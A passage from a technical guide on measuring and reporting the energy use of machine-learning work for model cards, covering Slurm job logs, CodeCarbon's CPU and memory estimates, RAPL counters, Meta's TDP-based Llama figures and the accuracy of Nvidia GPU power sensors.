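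Companies seem to follow the same pattern as Olmo 3 and Moshi. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. These are shares of spending, and shares of electricity may differ because GPUs are often less busy during experiments than during final runs.

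In 2026, Morrison and colleagues recommended that developers at least report the resources used for development as a multiple of those used for final training. This is good advice for developers who know their own ratio. A ratio from another project is a poor substitute because ratios vary widely. The whole Noor project used 1.25 times as much as its final training, while the whole Moshi project used more than 25 times as much.

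### Recovering the hours from logs

Authors who kept no record of their hours can often recover them. Many shared clusters use Slurm, a program that assigns jobs to machines and can keep a record of each one. gracehpc's *Methodology*, which documents a tool for estimating emissions from these records, lists the relevant fields. For a project that ran in March and April 2026, a user could enter:

```
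sacct --start 2026-03-01 --end 2026-05-01 \
  --format JobID,JobName,WorkDir,State,Elapsed,AllocTRES,ConsumedEnergyRaw
```

`Elapsed` is the clock time, and `AllocTRES` lists the hardware that Slurm reserved, including any GPUs. `State` shows whether a job completed or failed, and the author should count both kinds for every team member. `JobName` and `WorkDir` (the job's folder) help separate the project's jobs from the user's other work. On clusters with energy counters, `ConsumedEnergyRaw` gives the energy in joules (3.6 million joules make 1 kWh). Slurm prints the steps within each job on separate lines, so the author should add up only the times for whole jobs.

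Suppose the log contains three jobs:

| Job | State | Clock hours | GPUs | Device-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Completed | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| First attempt | Failed | 1.5 | 8 | 12 |
| Final run | Completed | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | | 17.5 | | 98 |

At 300 watts per GPU, the 98 device-hours come to 29.4 kWh. Multiplying the 17.5 clock hours by the power of all eight GPUs would give 42 kWh, which is 43% too high, because the search used only one GPU. To report this in the card, the author can divide 98 by eight, enter 12.25 hours at 2,400 watts, and explain the conversion in the comments.

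GPU-hours can be added together only if all the GPUs are of the same type. Each chip that generated Olmo 3's training data contains two processors, which the team counted as separate GPUs drawing about 200 watts each. The GPUs that trained the models drew about 600 watts each for comparable work. A model card therefore needs a separate line for each type of GPU, with its hours and power draw.

Without a scheduler, the author can use the start and end times in experiment-tracking software or the dates of saved model files. A cloud invoice is a useful cross-check, but it also includes hours when the rented server was idle.

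### Stating a margin

Logs are often incomplete. The 2026 paper *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* reports about 150 GPU-hours for its original runs and states that no timings for individual runs survive. It also names later experiments whose hours nobody recorded, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

*Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates* (2026) gives an approximate subtotal of 577.1 GPU-hours and lists what is missing, such as some failed attempts and the early start-up of programs. It also notes that the subtotal already includes two smaller figures, of about 278 and 78 hours. Adding them again would give 932 hours, which is 62% too many. A later set of 36 runs took another 627 hours of training, more than doubling the recorded time. Authors who fill in a card before revising a paper should therefore update it afterwards.

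Missing runs can only add hours, so the recorded total is a minimum. To get a maximum, the author estimates how many runs are missing and how long each could have lasted. If the logs show 140 hours and about 20 runs of at most an hour each are missing, the total is between 140 and 160 hours. The author can enter 150 hours with that range. If nobody can estimate the missing runs, it is more honest to report "at least 140 hours" than to invent a margin.

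It makes sense to look for the largest runs first. In the Moshi logs, 13% of the runs took 89% of the compute. If an author recovered the compute for those runs exactly but was off by half on the others, the total would be off by only 5.5%.

### What counts as one inference

For a model that reads a document and returns a label, an average per document works well if the test covers several thousand documents. The model card should also give the batch size, the number of samples the GPU processes at once. The GPU has to read the model's weights from memory for each batch, whatever its size, so a larger batch spreads the energy used for that read over more samples.

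Batch size can have a very large effect on the energy used by models that generate text. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the batch size from 1 to 64 on one GPU cut the energy per token (a word or part of a word) by a factor of 43 to 47. Chung, Wu and colleagues found reductions by a factor of three to five in *Where Do the Joules Go* (2026), so the size of the effect depends on the set-up.

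The request rate matters for the same reason. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues sent the same 2,400 prompts to the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights. When all the prompts arrived at once, the GPU used 0.018 kWh. At one prompt per second, it used 0.358 kWh, about 20 times as much.

"One sample" is a poor unit for these models because their answers vary so much in length. Chung and colleagues ran the same model on the same type of GPU for two tasks. An average chat response had 627 tokens and used 95 joules, while a response to a reasoning problem had 7,035 tokens and used 2,192 joules. The reasoning response was 11 times as long and used about twice as much energy per token, partly because long answers fill the GPU's memory, which reduces the batch size.

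Energy per token is not enough either. A longer answer can lower the energy per token, because it spreads the fixed energy of a request over more tokens, while raising the energy per request (*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, 2026). Token counts are also an unreliable way to compare models' energy use. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) found that ranking models by tokens generated put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy. Two models with nearly the same token count differed in energy use by a factor of 23.

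The author should report energy per response and per output token, along with the task, the hardware, the batch size and the average prompt and answer lengths. If the model has a reasoning mode, the author should say whether it was on.

Timing a text generator also takes more care, because the server replaces finished requests with new ones and the batch is smaller at the beginning and end of a test. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) counts only the steady period in between. To estimate the energy per response, it divides the energy used in that period by the number of tokens generated, then multiplies by the average number of tokens per response. Yang and Armour isolate the steady period by cutting the first 10% and the last 15% of the test's running time.

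In a one-hour test, this leaves 45 minutes. A GPU drawing 300 watts uses 0.225 kWh, or 810,000 joules, in that time. If it generates 2.7 million tokens, each takes 0.3 joules, and an average response of 500 tokens takes 150 joules. At 350 g/kWh, that is about 15 milligrams of CO2eq per response.

This figure applies to a busy server. Someone who runs the model on their own machine, one question at a time, will probably use far more energy per response. If the author expects people to use the model that way, a second test with a batch size of 1 is worth running.

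## Estimating power when the work runs on CPUs

After working out the hours, the author needs to estimate the power in watts. CPUs do all the work for many small models, such as logistic regression, and they load and prepare the data for most jobs that train on GPUs. The simplest way to estimate their power is to assume they draw their full TDP. The best way that needs no extra equipment is to read the processor's RAPL counters, but many authors can't read these on the machines they use.

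### Full TDP

A processor drawing its full TDP of 205 watts would use 2.05 kWh in a ten-hour job. Actual use can be lower or higher because TDP is neither the average nor the maximum draw, although an Intel support page equates it with consumption "under the maximum theoretical load". AMD's Ryzen 7 7700X has a TDP of 105 watts, but Tech4Gamers' *TDP Ratings Are Misleading* reports an average draw of 91 watts and a maximum of 137 watts.

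How far TDP is from the real draw depends mostly on how busy the processor is. CodeCarbon, an open-source Python package that estimates the energy and emissions of a program while it runs, is probably the tool that most readers of a card will meet. CodeCarbon's *RAPL Metrics* gives counter readings for three computers:

| Processor | TDP | Idle or nearly idle | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7-7600U (laptop) | 15 W | 1.4 W | 15.7 W |
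| Intel Core Ultra 7 265H (laptop) | 28 W | 3.9 W | 21.4 W |
| AMD Threadripper 1950X (desktop) | 180 W | 30–39 W | 172 W |

The processors drew between 76% and 105% of their TDP under the stress test, and between 10% and 21% when nearly idle. Full TDP is therefore a fair estimate for a job that keeps every core busy, but it can be five to ten times too high for one that spends most of its time waiting for data.

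### Scaling TDP by load

Scaling TDP by the load, which is the share of the processor's capacity in use, improves the estimate. CodeCarbon does this when it can't read a hardware counter. Its current version, 3.3.3, dates from 22 November 2026.

According to its *Methodology*, CodeCarbon first looks for the processor in a list of more than 2,000 Intel and AMD models. If it recognises the model but has no TDP for it, it assumes 4 watts per thread. A thread is one of the streams of instructions that a processor can run at the same time, and many cores run two. At 4 watts per thread, the 32-thread Threadripper mentioned earlier would get 128 watts, which is 29% less than its real TDP. If CodeCarbon can't identify the model at all, it assumes 85 watts.

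CodeCarbon then applies one of two formulas. By default it estimates the power of the whole machine:

power = TDP × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

If the user asks for a single process, it uses a different formula:

power = TDP × load

Here the load is the share of all the cores' capacity that the process and its subprocesses use. For a 205-watt processor, the two formulas give:

| Load | Whole machine | One process |
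|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.5 W | 0 W |
| 25% | 23.4 W | 51.3 W |
| 50% | 43.6 W | 102.5 W |
| 75% | 98.3 W | 153.8 W |
| 90% | 155.0 W | 184.5 W |
| 100% | 205.0 W | 205.0 W |

If the processor runs at a steady 50% load for 10 hours and one process causes all of that load, full TDP gives 2.05 kWh, the process formula 1.03 kWh and the machine formula 0.44 kWh. The highest estimate is 4.7 times the lowest. The machine formula also gives a lower estimate than the process formula at every load between about 10% and 100%, even though a machine can't use less energy than one of the processes running on it.

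CodeCarbon's developers write that neither the cube nor the 10% floor has a source in the code, and call them "plausible defaults, not measurements". The cube may have been chosen because a processor's power rises roughly with the cube of its clock speed when the voltage rises too. But the load in the formula measures how much of the time the cores are busy, and a core that works at full speed half the time should need about half the extra energy of one that is always busy.

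The cube also makes the result depend on how the load varies over time. If all the cores alternate each minute between fully busy and idle, the average load is 50%. CodeCarbon samples the power every second in this mode, so its estimate would alternate between 205 and 20.5 watts, and it would report 1.13 kWh after 10 hours. If half the cores are busy all the time, the average load is the same, but CodeCarbon would report 0.44 kWh. For the same reason, an author who applies the machine formula by hand to an average load will usually get too low a figure.

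CodeCarbon's *Improve Measurement Accuracy with RAPL* reports that the load estimate deviated from RAPL by roughly −60% to +190%, depending on the processor and the load. If RAPL showed 1 kWh, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.9 kWh. An author usually has only the estimate, and an estimate of 1 kWh could correspond to a RAPL reading of 0.34 to 2.5 kWh. These deviations apply only to the machine formula, not to estimates for a single process.

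CodeCarbon's notes on one comparison list two rented servers, one with an AMD EPYC 8024P and the other with two Intel Xeon E5-2620 v3 processors, and a matrix-multiplication stress test, but include no results for either server. The readings from the three computers above allow a small check at the two ends of the load scale, but none is from the middle, where the two formulas disagree most. For the Threadripper at 10% load, the machine formula gives 18 watts, about half the RAPL reading. At full load it gives 180 watts, about 5% too high. Tests against external meters have also found larger errors for runs that use only the CPU.

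Some settings make the result worse without an obvious warning. Users who know their processor's TDP may enter it as `force_cpu_power` to help the software, but this replaces the hardware counters with the load estimate, even where the counters work. CodeCarbon also normally uses the load estimate on Macs with Apple's own chips. If the library that reports the load is missing, CodeCarbon assumes a constant half of TDP.

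### The share of cores on a shared machine

On a cluster, several people's jobs often run on the same processor. Attributing all of the processor's energy use to one job overestimates that job's share, and if every user did this, they would report the same energy on several model cards.

The simplest correction is to multiply the processor's energy use by the share of its cores the job reserved. For example, a 205-watt processor uses 2.05 kWh in 10 hours, so a job that reserves 8 of its 32 cores for that time accounts for a quarter of that, or 0.51 kWh. Reserved cores are a better basis than busy ones if the scheduler keeps other users off them, because no one else can use a reserved core even when it is idle. A job that reserved the whole machine should count all of it.

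The same problem occurs on rented virtual machines, where it is harder to notice. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that gets part of a real one, for instance 8 of a processor's 64 threads. If the job keeps those 8 threads busy, software inside the virtual machine measures a load of 100%. CodeCarbon's formulas then give the full TDP of the physical processor, which is eight times the job's share. The author can correct this by looking up the processor's total number of threads and multiplying the estimate by 8/64.

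Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, ran into these limits on university clusters in Dresden and Leipzig. They compared language models on GPUs with older methods that run mainly on CPUs. RAPL was unavailable, so CodeCarbon estimated the CPU's energy from TDP and utilisation. Zschache and Hartwig point out that an overestimate would inflate the figures for the older methods and hardly affect those for the language models. They still found the older methods more efficient, so they treat the measured advantage as a lower bound.

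Their argument is sound if the estimate was too high. That is likely on a shared machine, where the software can't separate one user's cores from another's, but it isn't certain, because the load estimate can also be 60% too low. For a comparison between CPU and GPU models, the direction of the error matters more than its size, and an author who can't determine the direction should say so.

### How the RAPL counters work

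Intel introduced RAPL in 2011 to let processors limit their own power. To do that, a processor has to track the energy it uses, and it stores the running total in registers that software can read. *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (Thamm and Leser, 2025) explains that the first version calculated energy from the processor's activity, and that voltage regulators built into the chip made real power measurement possible starting with Intel's Haswell generation. AMD's counters work more like Intel's first version.

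On Linux, the totals appear as ordinary files, in microjoules (millionths of a joule), and the processor updates them about every millisecond. A user with permission can read one like this:

```
cat /sys/class/powercap/intel-rapl:0/name
cat /sys/class/powercap/intel-rapl:0/energy_uj
```

The first line shows which part of the system the counter covers, and the second shows the total. If the total rises by 5,400,000,000 microjoules in 60 seconds, the processor used 5,400 joules, or 0.0015 kWh. Dividing 5,400 joules by 60 seconds gives an average of 90 watts.

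Software has to read the counter often during a long job, not only at the start and end, because the register returns to zero when it is full and nothing records that this has happened. Whenever a new value is lower than the previous one, the software has to add the register's full range. On a Xeon Silver 4314, Thamm and Leser saw the register reset after 52 minutes of mixed work, so it would reset 11 times in a ten-hour job at the same power. Other processors fill the register much faster, and the training course *HPC HW Power Monitoring* gives a typical interval of 60 to 100 seconds. CodeCarbon's default reading interval of 15 seconds is short enough.

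### What the domains cover

RAPL divides the system into domains, each with its own counter. Which ones exist depends on the processor.

| Domain | What it covers | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Package | The whole processor, including cores, caches, memory controller and any built-in graphics | Contains core and uncore |
| Core | All the cores together | Part of package |
| Uncore | Mainly the built-in graphics | Part of package |
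| DRAM | The memory modules | Separate from package |
| Psys | The package and some other parts of the computer | Contains package |

Adding overlapping domains counts the same energy more than once. On the i7-7600U laptop under load, psys showed 30.0 watts, package 15.7, core 14.0, DRAM 1.2 and uncore 0.5. The sum is 61.5 watts, nearly four times what the processor drew. CodeCarbon uses only the package domain by default. Users can switch to psys, but it is less dependable. When the same laptop was idle, psys showed 12.2 watts, although the battery was supplying only 9.3 watts to the entire computer.

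Some AMD processors consist of several pieces of silicon, and Linux may list a separate package counter for each, although every counter shows the energy of the whole processor. CodeCarbon once counted the Threadripper's power twice, adding two readings of about 68 watts to get 137. Current versions of CodeCarbon detect these duplicates. A server with two physical processors also has two package counters, but each measures a different processor, so the author should add them.

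Sources disagree about what the DRAM domain measures. CodeCarbon describes it as the power of the memory controller and leaves it out by default. *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026), *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026), and Thamm and Leser all describe it as the energy of the memory itself. This is more plausible, because the memory controller is on the processor chip and the package domain already includes it. An author who has both counters should add the DRAM reading to the package reading. This is not always possible, since *Energy Efficiency Aspects of the AMD Zen 2 Architecture* (2021) found no DRAM domain on the processors it tested.

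RAPL has no domain for a single core, so on a shared machine the author still has to divide the reading among jobs. Thamm and Leser suggest using each job's CPU time, the total time it kept cores busy. Suppose the package counter shows 1.2 kWh over 10 hours on a 32-core processor. All the jobs together used 200 of the 320 available core-hours, and the author's job used 60. Dividing by the hours used gives the job 60/200 of the energy, or 0.36 kWh. Dividing by the hours available, as CodeCarbon does for a single process, gives it 60/320, or 0.23 kWh. The second method leaves 0.45 kWh unassigned to any job, so the first is better for an institution that wants to add up the energy figures in its model cards.

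### How accurate RAPL is

RAPL can be wrong about the processor, and it leaves out much of the computer. It helps to keep these two problems apart.

Estimates of RAPL's accuracy vary widely. *HPC HW Power Monitoring* gives a typical accuracy of 5 to 10% against external meters. In *Tooling the Tools*, Huo (2026) put sensors on the lines between the power supply and the components and found that RAPL's readings were 20 to 30% too low on several generations of processors. In *Tooling More Tools* (2026), Huo added that the error varies with the processor and even with the instructions it is running, so a single correction factor can't correct it.

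A study of Linux suggests that the error is smaller on at least one type of server. Fortz, Perez and Acher (2026), in *Trading Joules for Options*, compiled the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, thousands of times in different configurations. They recorded RAPL's package and DRAM domains while a meter in the rack measured the whole server. For servers with one Xeon Gold 5220, they obtained an almost exact relationship:

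server power = 46 W + 1.13 × RAPL power

If RAPL had missed a constant 20% of the processor's power, each additional watt it reported would have raised the meter reading by at least 1.25 watts. The measured increase was 1.13 watts, which also includes losses in the power supply. A fixed shortfall could still be part of the 46 watts, but a proportional error as large as Huo's does not fit the measurements from these servers.

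By the same formula, the server draws 159 watts when RAPL reads 100. RAPL leaves out the other 59 watts, which go to fans, disks, the network card, the mainboard and the power supply. Across the configurations, RAPL covered 58 to 68% of the server's energy. Huo gives a similar figure, about 60%, for work that keeps the CPU busy. The share falls when the processor has less to do, because the 46 watts in the formula stay the same. The 2021 study found that on AMD's Zen 2 processors, the package domain was a poor basis for estimating the power of the whole system.

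Fortz and colleagues also found that servers with identical hardware differed by up to 8% in their RAPL readings. The differences were stable, so repeating a run on the same server doesn't remove them. Two runs were usually enough to get within 5% of a server's own average, so any further runs are better done on a second server. An author with only one server should avoid giving a RAPL figure to three digits as if it applied to every processor of that model.

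### Why the counters are often blocked

Power readings can reveal what a processor is doing. In an attack called PLATYPUS, a program reads the RAPL counters to infer what other programs on the same machine are doing, and can even recover encryption keys. According to CodeCarbon, recovering a key took 26 to 277 hours in published tests, and the program under attack had to repeat the same operation throughout. Linux has since allowed only the administrator to read the counters by default.

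On their own machines, authors can make the counters readable until the next restart with one command:

```
sudo chmod a+r /sys/class/powercap/*/energy_uj
```

This lets every local user read them. For permanent use, CodeCarbon's developers recommend a dedicated user group, which is also more reasonable to ask of a cluster's administrator. If the administrator refuses, Slurm's job records may still include an energy reading, because some clusters collect it centrally.

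Virtual machines usually have no RAPL counters, so permission to read them doesn't help, and someone renting a virtual machine normally has to estimate power use. Most containers, which are isolated packages of software that share the host's operating system, also lack the counters, but whoever controls the host can pass the counter files into a container. Windows 11 exposes the same counters without administrator rights, unless it is running in a virtual machine.

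When CodeCarbon lacks permission to read RAPL, it prints a warning and uses the load estimate instead. CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that this warning is easy to miss in a notebook or among a training program's messages. Before a long run, the author should do a short test and check that the output includes "CPU Tracking Method: RAPL".

### Memory

TDP and the package domain both leave out the memory modules. Without a usable DRAM counter, CodeCarbon estimates the number of modules from the total capacity and assumes 5 watts for each of the first four and slightly less for any others. For ARM processors, it assumes 1.5 watts per module. It estimates four modules and 20 watts for a desktop with 64 GB, and eight modules and 38 watts for a server with 128 GB. CodeCarbon's developers write that neither the 5-watt figure nor the reductions have a source.

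In the ten-hour example, 38 watts of memory would add 0.38 kWh to the 0.44 kWh from the machine formula. Nearly half of the total would then come from an assumed constant that doesn't change with the work.

CodeCarbon's minimum of 10 watts for Intel and AMD machines is too high for laptops. When idle, the Core Ultra 7 laptop drew only 6 watts from its battery for the whole machine, including the processor.

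The memory estimate also depends on the version of CodeCarbon. Before version 3, CodeCarbon assumed 3 watts per 8 GB, the same 0.375 watts per gigabyte that Zschache and Hartwig report. That rule gives 384 watts for a server with 1 TB of memory, while the current one gives 38. Two cards for the same job could therefore differ by more than 300 watts because only one author had updated the software. Authors who know how many memory modules they have can set the wattage with `force_ram_power`. It is best to list memory separately so that a reader can replace the figure.

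### Choosing a method and filling in the card

The choice depends on whether the counters are readable and how busy the processor was.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Counters readable, no other jobs | RAPL package, plus DRAM if available |
| Counters readable, other jobs running | The same, multiplied by the job's share of CPU time |
| Counters readable for only some of the runs | Average RAPL power of a typical run × all hours |
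| No counters, nearly all cores busy | TDP × share of cores reserved |
| No counters, partly busy processor | TDP × load, with a wide range |

Measuring a typical run helps authors who have to reconstruct the energy use of past experiments. Fortz and colleagues tested this on 200 configurations, predicting the energy use of each from its running time and the average wattage of the others. The median error against RAPL was 4.7%. The worst was 52%, because two of the jobs worked at full power for three minutes and then did very little for eight. The typical run should therefore have the same mix of computing and waiting as the runs being estimated.

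For a partly busy processor without counters, TDP × load is a reasonable central estimate. It is no better supported by evidence than CodeCarbon's machine formula, but it is easy to check and doesn't depend on how the load is spread over time. In the example, the author would report 1.03 kWh, with a range from 0.44 kWh (the machine formula) to 2.05 kWh (full TDP). That is roughly a factor of two in each direction, about as expected from the comparison with RAPL. If the job used only some of the cores of a shared machine, the load should include only that job.

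The card's power field asks for peak power, but a RAPL reading gives energy. Dividing it by the hours gives the average power, which is the right number for the formula. If the counters show 0.9 kWh for a ten-hour job, the author enters 90 watts and marks it as an average. For this job, the comments could read:

"CPU power is the average over 10 hours (0.9 kWh), read from the RAPL package domain with CodeCarbon 3.3.3. The work ran on one processor with a TDP of 205 W, with no other jobs running. The figure excludes memory, fans, disks and power supply losses, so it is too low for the whole server."

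If the software fell back on the load estimate, the comment should give the formula and the TDP it used, because a reader can't tell from "CodeCarbon" alone whether the power figure came from a hardware reading or a guess of 4 watts per thread.

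## Estimating power when the work runs on GPUs

GPU power is easier to measure than CPU power because Nvidia lets users read a GPU's power sensor without administrator rights. Even so, Meta's model cards for its Llama language models rely on thermal design power (TDP). That estimate can be several times too high for a lightly loaded GPU. It also leaves out the rest of the server, which may draw more power than the GPU.

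### Device-hours times TDP

On its card for Llama 4, Meta (2025) reports 7.38 million GPU-hours of training on Nvidia's H100, with a TDP of 700 watts, and emissions of 1,999 tons of CO2eq. It gives neither the energy nor the carbon intensity, but a reader can derive both:

7,380,000 GPU-hours × 0.7 kW = 5,166,000 kWh

1,999,000,000 g ÷ 5,166,000 kWh = 387 g/kWh

Meta gives the same kind of figures for the earlier Llama 3.1 models, so the calculation works for each model in both families:

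| Model | GPU-hours | Energy at 700 W | Reported emissions | Implied carbon intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 1.02 million kWh | 420 t | 411 g/kWh |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 4.90 million kWh | 2,040 t | 416 g/kWh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 21.59 million kWh | 8,930 t | 414 g/kWh |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 million | 3.50 million kWh | 1,354 t | 387 g/kWh |
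| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 million | 1.67 million kWh | 645 t | 387 g/kWh |

The implied intensities are plausible for a mixed grid and nearly constant within each family. Meta therefore seems to have multiplied the GPU-hours by one fixed factor per family. The small differences among the Llama 3.1 models could come from rounding.

Meta describes the power column as "peak power capacity per GPU device used, adjusted for power usage efficiency", but the 700 watts listed is the H100's TDP, with no adjustment. If Meta applied the adjustment to the emissions instead, the emissions figures already include cooling and other overhead, and the grid's real carbon intensity was lower than the value calculated from the table.

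In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, Hugging Face user mrchrisadams (2024) pointed out that the methodology link on the Llama 3.1 card leads to a paper that appears to be about Google. Nobody from Meta replied in the thread. The user found a fuller explanation in Meta's Llama 2 paper, which uses TDP in place of actual power and leaves out the network between servers, the non-GPU parts of each server and the cooling. Meta may have used the same method for the later models, but readers can't confirm this from those models' cards.

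### When TDP is too high

An H100 can draw its full TDP. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a comparison of the H100 and H200, kept both chips at 700 watts for at least ten minutes, using test programs with random data to push the power as high as possible. A large, well-tuned training run may come fairly close to that level.

Small models often draw far less than the GPU's TDP. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small image classifiers on an H100. (NAS is neural architecture search, the automated search for good network designs.) The GPU drew between 146 and 305 watts, or 21 to 44% of the 700-watt TDP of Meta's cards. Using 700 watts for these runs would overestimate the GPU's energy use by a factor of 2.3 to 4.8. Kocher and colleagues give the H100's maximum as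 800 watts, and using that figure would make the overestimate slightly larger.

Multiplying TDP by the GPU utilisation that nvidia-smi displays is an unreliable way to correct for this, although the same method can be used with CPU load. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) explains that GPU utilisation is the share of time during which at least one program is running on the GPU. A program that runs continuously on a small part of the chip therefore gives a utilisation of 100%. Kocher and colleagues found that power rose with utilisation when they trained on one GPU, but was unrelated to it when they trained on four at once (a correlation of −0.03). A few minutes of sensor readings from a typical run will usually give a better estimate.

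The author also has to find the right TDP. The H100 NVL, a version for standard expansion slots, has a TDP of 400 watts, so entering 700 would raise the estimate by 75%. The newer B200 and B300 have TDPs of 1,000 and 1,100 watts, according to *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026). Operators can cap a GPU's power below its TDP. Meta trained Llama 2 on two clusters with the same type of GPU, one capped at 400 watts and the other at 350. The author can find such a cap by checking the power limit in nvidia-smi, but not from a specification sheet.

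### Instantaneous power, averages and energy counters

Nvidia's software offers three kinds of reading:

- **Instantaneous power** is the latest value from the sensor, in watts. In practice it is an average over some tens of milliseconds.
- **Average power** covers the previous second. According to Nvidia's documentation, as summarised in *On the energy efficiency of sparse matrix computations on multi-GPU clusters* (2025), this is NVML's standard power reading on most GPUs of the Ampere generation (introduced in 2020) and later. The A100 is an exception and returns the instantaneous value.
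- **Cumulative energy** is a running total in millijoules. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption* defines it as the energy the GPU has used since the driver was last reloaded.

The energy counter is the best choice for a card. The author only has to read it once before the run and once after. Power readings have to continue throughout the run, they miss any change in load between two readings, and they are lost if the software stalls. If the counter rises by 10,800,000,000 millijoules in ten hours, the GPU used 10.8 million joules, or 3 kWh, at an average of 300 watts.

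One-second averages are a particular problem for short tasks because they include power the GPU drew before the task began. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* therefore uses the counter as its main measure and the power readings only as a rough check.

This Python script reads the counter for one GPU:

```
import pynvml
pynvml.nvmlInit()
gpu = pynvml.nvmlDeviceGetHandleByIndex(0)
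start = pynvml.nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption(gpu)
# the training run goes here
end = pynvml.nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption(gpu)
print((end - start) / 3.6e9, "kWh")
```

Not every GPU has the counter. CodeCarbon lists Nvidia cards older than the 2017 Volta generation among those without it. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) describes the counter as also missing from workstation and consumer cards, including fairly recent ones. For a newer server card used in that paper, the list of fields in nvidia-smi wrongly indicated that the card had no counter, so it is worth trying the call above before concluding that a card lacks one.

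CodeCarbon reads the GPU's energy counter where it can. If the counter is missing or fails, CodeCarbon prints a warning, samples the power once a second and multiplies the average by the length of the interval. If the counter comes back, its total replaces the estimate, so no energy is counted twice. If the GPU reports 0 watts or CodeCarbon can't read the power either, the results will understate the GPU's energy use.

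The worst case is a machine on which CodeCarbon finds no supported library for reading the GPU. When it doesn't recognize a CPU, it falls back on a guess, but here it leaves out the GPU and counts only the CPU and memory. The total still looks like an ordinary result, so an author should check that the GPU energy in the output file is above zero before copying anything into the card. The software behind *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* sensibly stores the source of every energy figure alongside the figure and never accepts zero as a measurement.

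### Tests of Nvidia's sensors against a meter

*Part-Time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023), an Oxford study of over 70 Nvidia GPUs from 12 generations, is the most thorough test of GPU power sensors. For about 20 GPUs that they could physically reach, the researchers put a meter between the power supply and the card and compared its readings with those of nvidia-smi.

Under a steady load, most of the sensors were within 5% of the meter. Nvidia's documentation at the time listed an accuracy of within 5 watts, which is much stricter for a large GPU, since 5% of 700 watts is 35 watts. More recent Nvidia documentation gives 5%, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026). The comparison with the meter isn't exact, because the meter missed one of the card's supply lines, which can carry up to 10 watts.

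The error probably comes from the small resistors that the sensor uses to measure current, whose resistance varies slightly from one card to the next. For a given card, the error is a nearly constant percentage of the power. If a sensor reads 5% low, it does so before and after the author improves the program, so the percentage saved is still right. Comparing programs on two different cards is riskier, because one sensor could read 5% high and the other 5% low, which would make identical programs appear to differ by about 10%.

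Yang and colleagues also found that some sensors are switched on for only part of the time, in effect:

| GPU | What a reading covers |
|---|---|
| P100, V100 | 10 of every 20 milliseconds |
| Turing generation, such as the RTX 2080 Ti | The full 100 milliseconds between updates |
| A100 | 25 of every 100 milliseconds |
| RTX 3090, RTX 4090 | The previous second by default, or the full 100 milliseconds with the instant option |
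| H100 | The previous second by default, or 25 of every 100 milliseconds with the instant option |
| GH200 (GPU part) | 20 of every 100 milliseconds |

These results are for drivers released after version 530, from spring 2023. Earlier drivers behave differently on some cards, so the driver version belongs in the notes.

The A100's power sensor measures only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. Suppose each training step takes exactly 100 milliseconds, of which the GPU spends 25 waiting for data at 100 watts and 75 computing at 300 watts. The true average is 250 watts. The sensor shows 100 watts (60% too low) if it always measures during the wait, and 300 watts (20% too high) if it always measures during the computation. If a step takes 110 milliseconds instead, the sensor measures a different part of each step, and the average of many readings is close to 250 watts.

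Gaps in the sensor's sampling cause the largest errors for short jobs and for loads that repeat in time with the sensor. Yang and colleagues ran a program on an A100 that repeated the same calculation four times within 325 milliseconds, and nvidia-smi reported anywhere from 80 to 200 watts. With a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the errors had a standard deviation of up to 30%. With one that repeated every 25 milliseconds, each reading covered a whole cycle and the problem disappeared. Measuring a single inference is therefore the most likely way to get a bad figure for a model card. Measurements over hours of training are much more reliable, because the length of the steps varies a little and the readings eventually cover every part of them.

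To correct the problem, Yang and colleagues recommend this procedure:

1. Repeat the program 32 times, or for at least five seconds.
2. On GPUs with gaps in their readings, insert eight short pauses, evenly spaced, so that the sensor catches different parts of the program. They used 25 milliseconds on the A100.
3. Do this four times, with a random delay between the trials.
4. Discard the readings from the start, while the displayed power is still rising, and shift the rest to allow for the sensor's delay. With one-second averages on an RTX 3090, they discarded the first 1.25 seconds.

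They tested the procedure on nine programs, including image classification and language processing. When they ran each program once and used the readings as they were, the average error against the meter was 39.27%. With the procedure, it was 4.89%, which is about the error of the sensor itself. The "35%" improvement they report is a difference in percentage points. The 39.27% figure comes from running each program only once, so an author who trains for ten hours and skips the procedure should not expect an error that large.

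It is less clear how far this affects the energy counter. Yang and colleagues tested power readings, and the counter presumably depends on the same sensor, so the 5% error should carry over. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) assumes the gaps carry over too, so it measures under controlled conditions. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* treats the counter as exact for its purposes. The disagreement matters little for a long run, but for a short test it is safer to assume the gaps are there and repeat the task.

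### Newer and other GPUs

The GH200 combines a GPU and a CPU in one package. Yang and colleagues found that its "instant" reading rises when only the CPU is working, so it evidently covers both processors and probably the memory. The "average" reading covers the GPU alone. Adding a separate CPU figure to the instant reading therefore counts the CPU twice.

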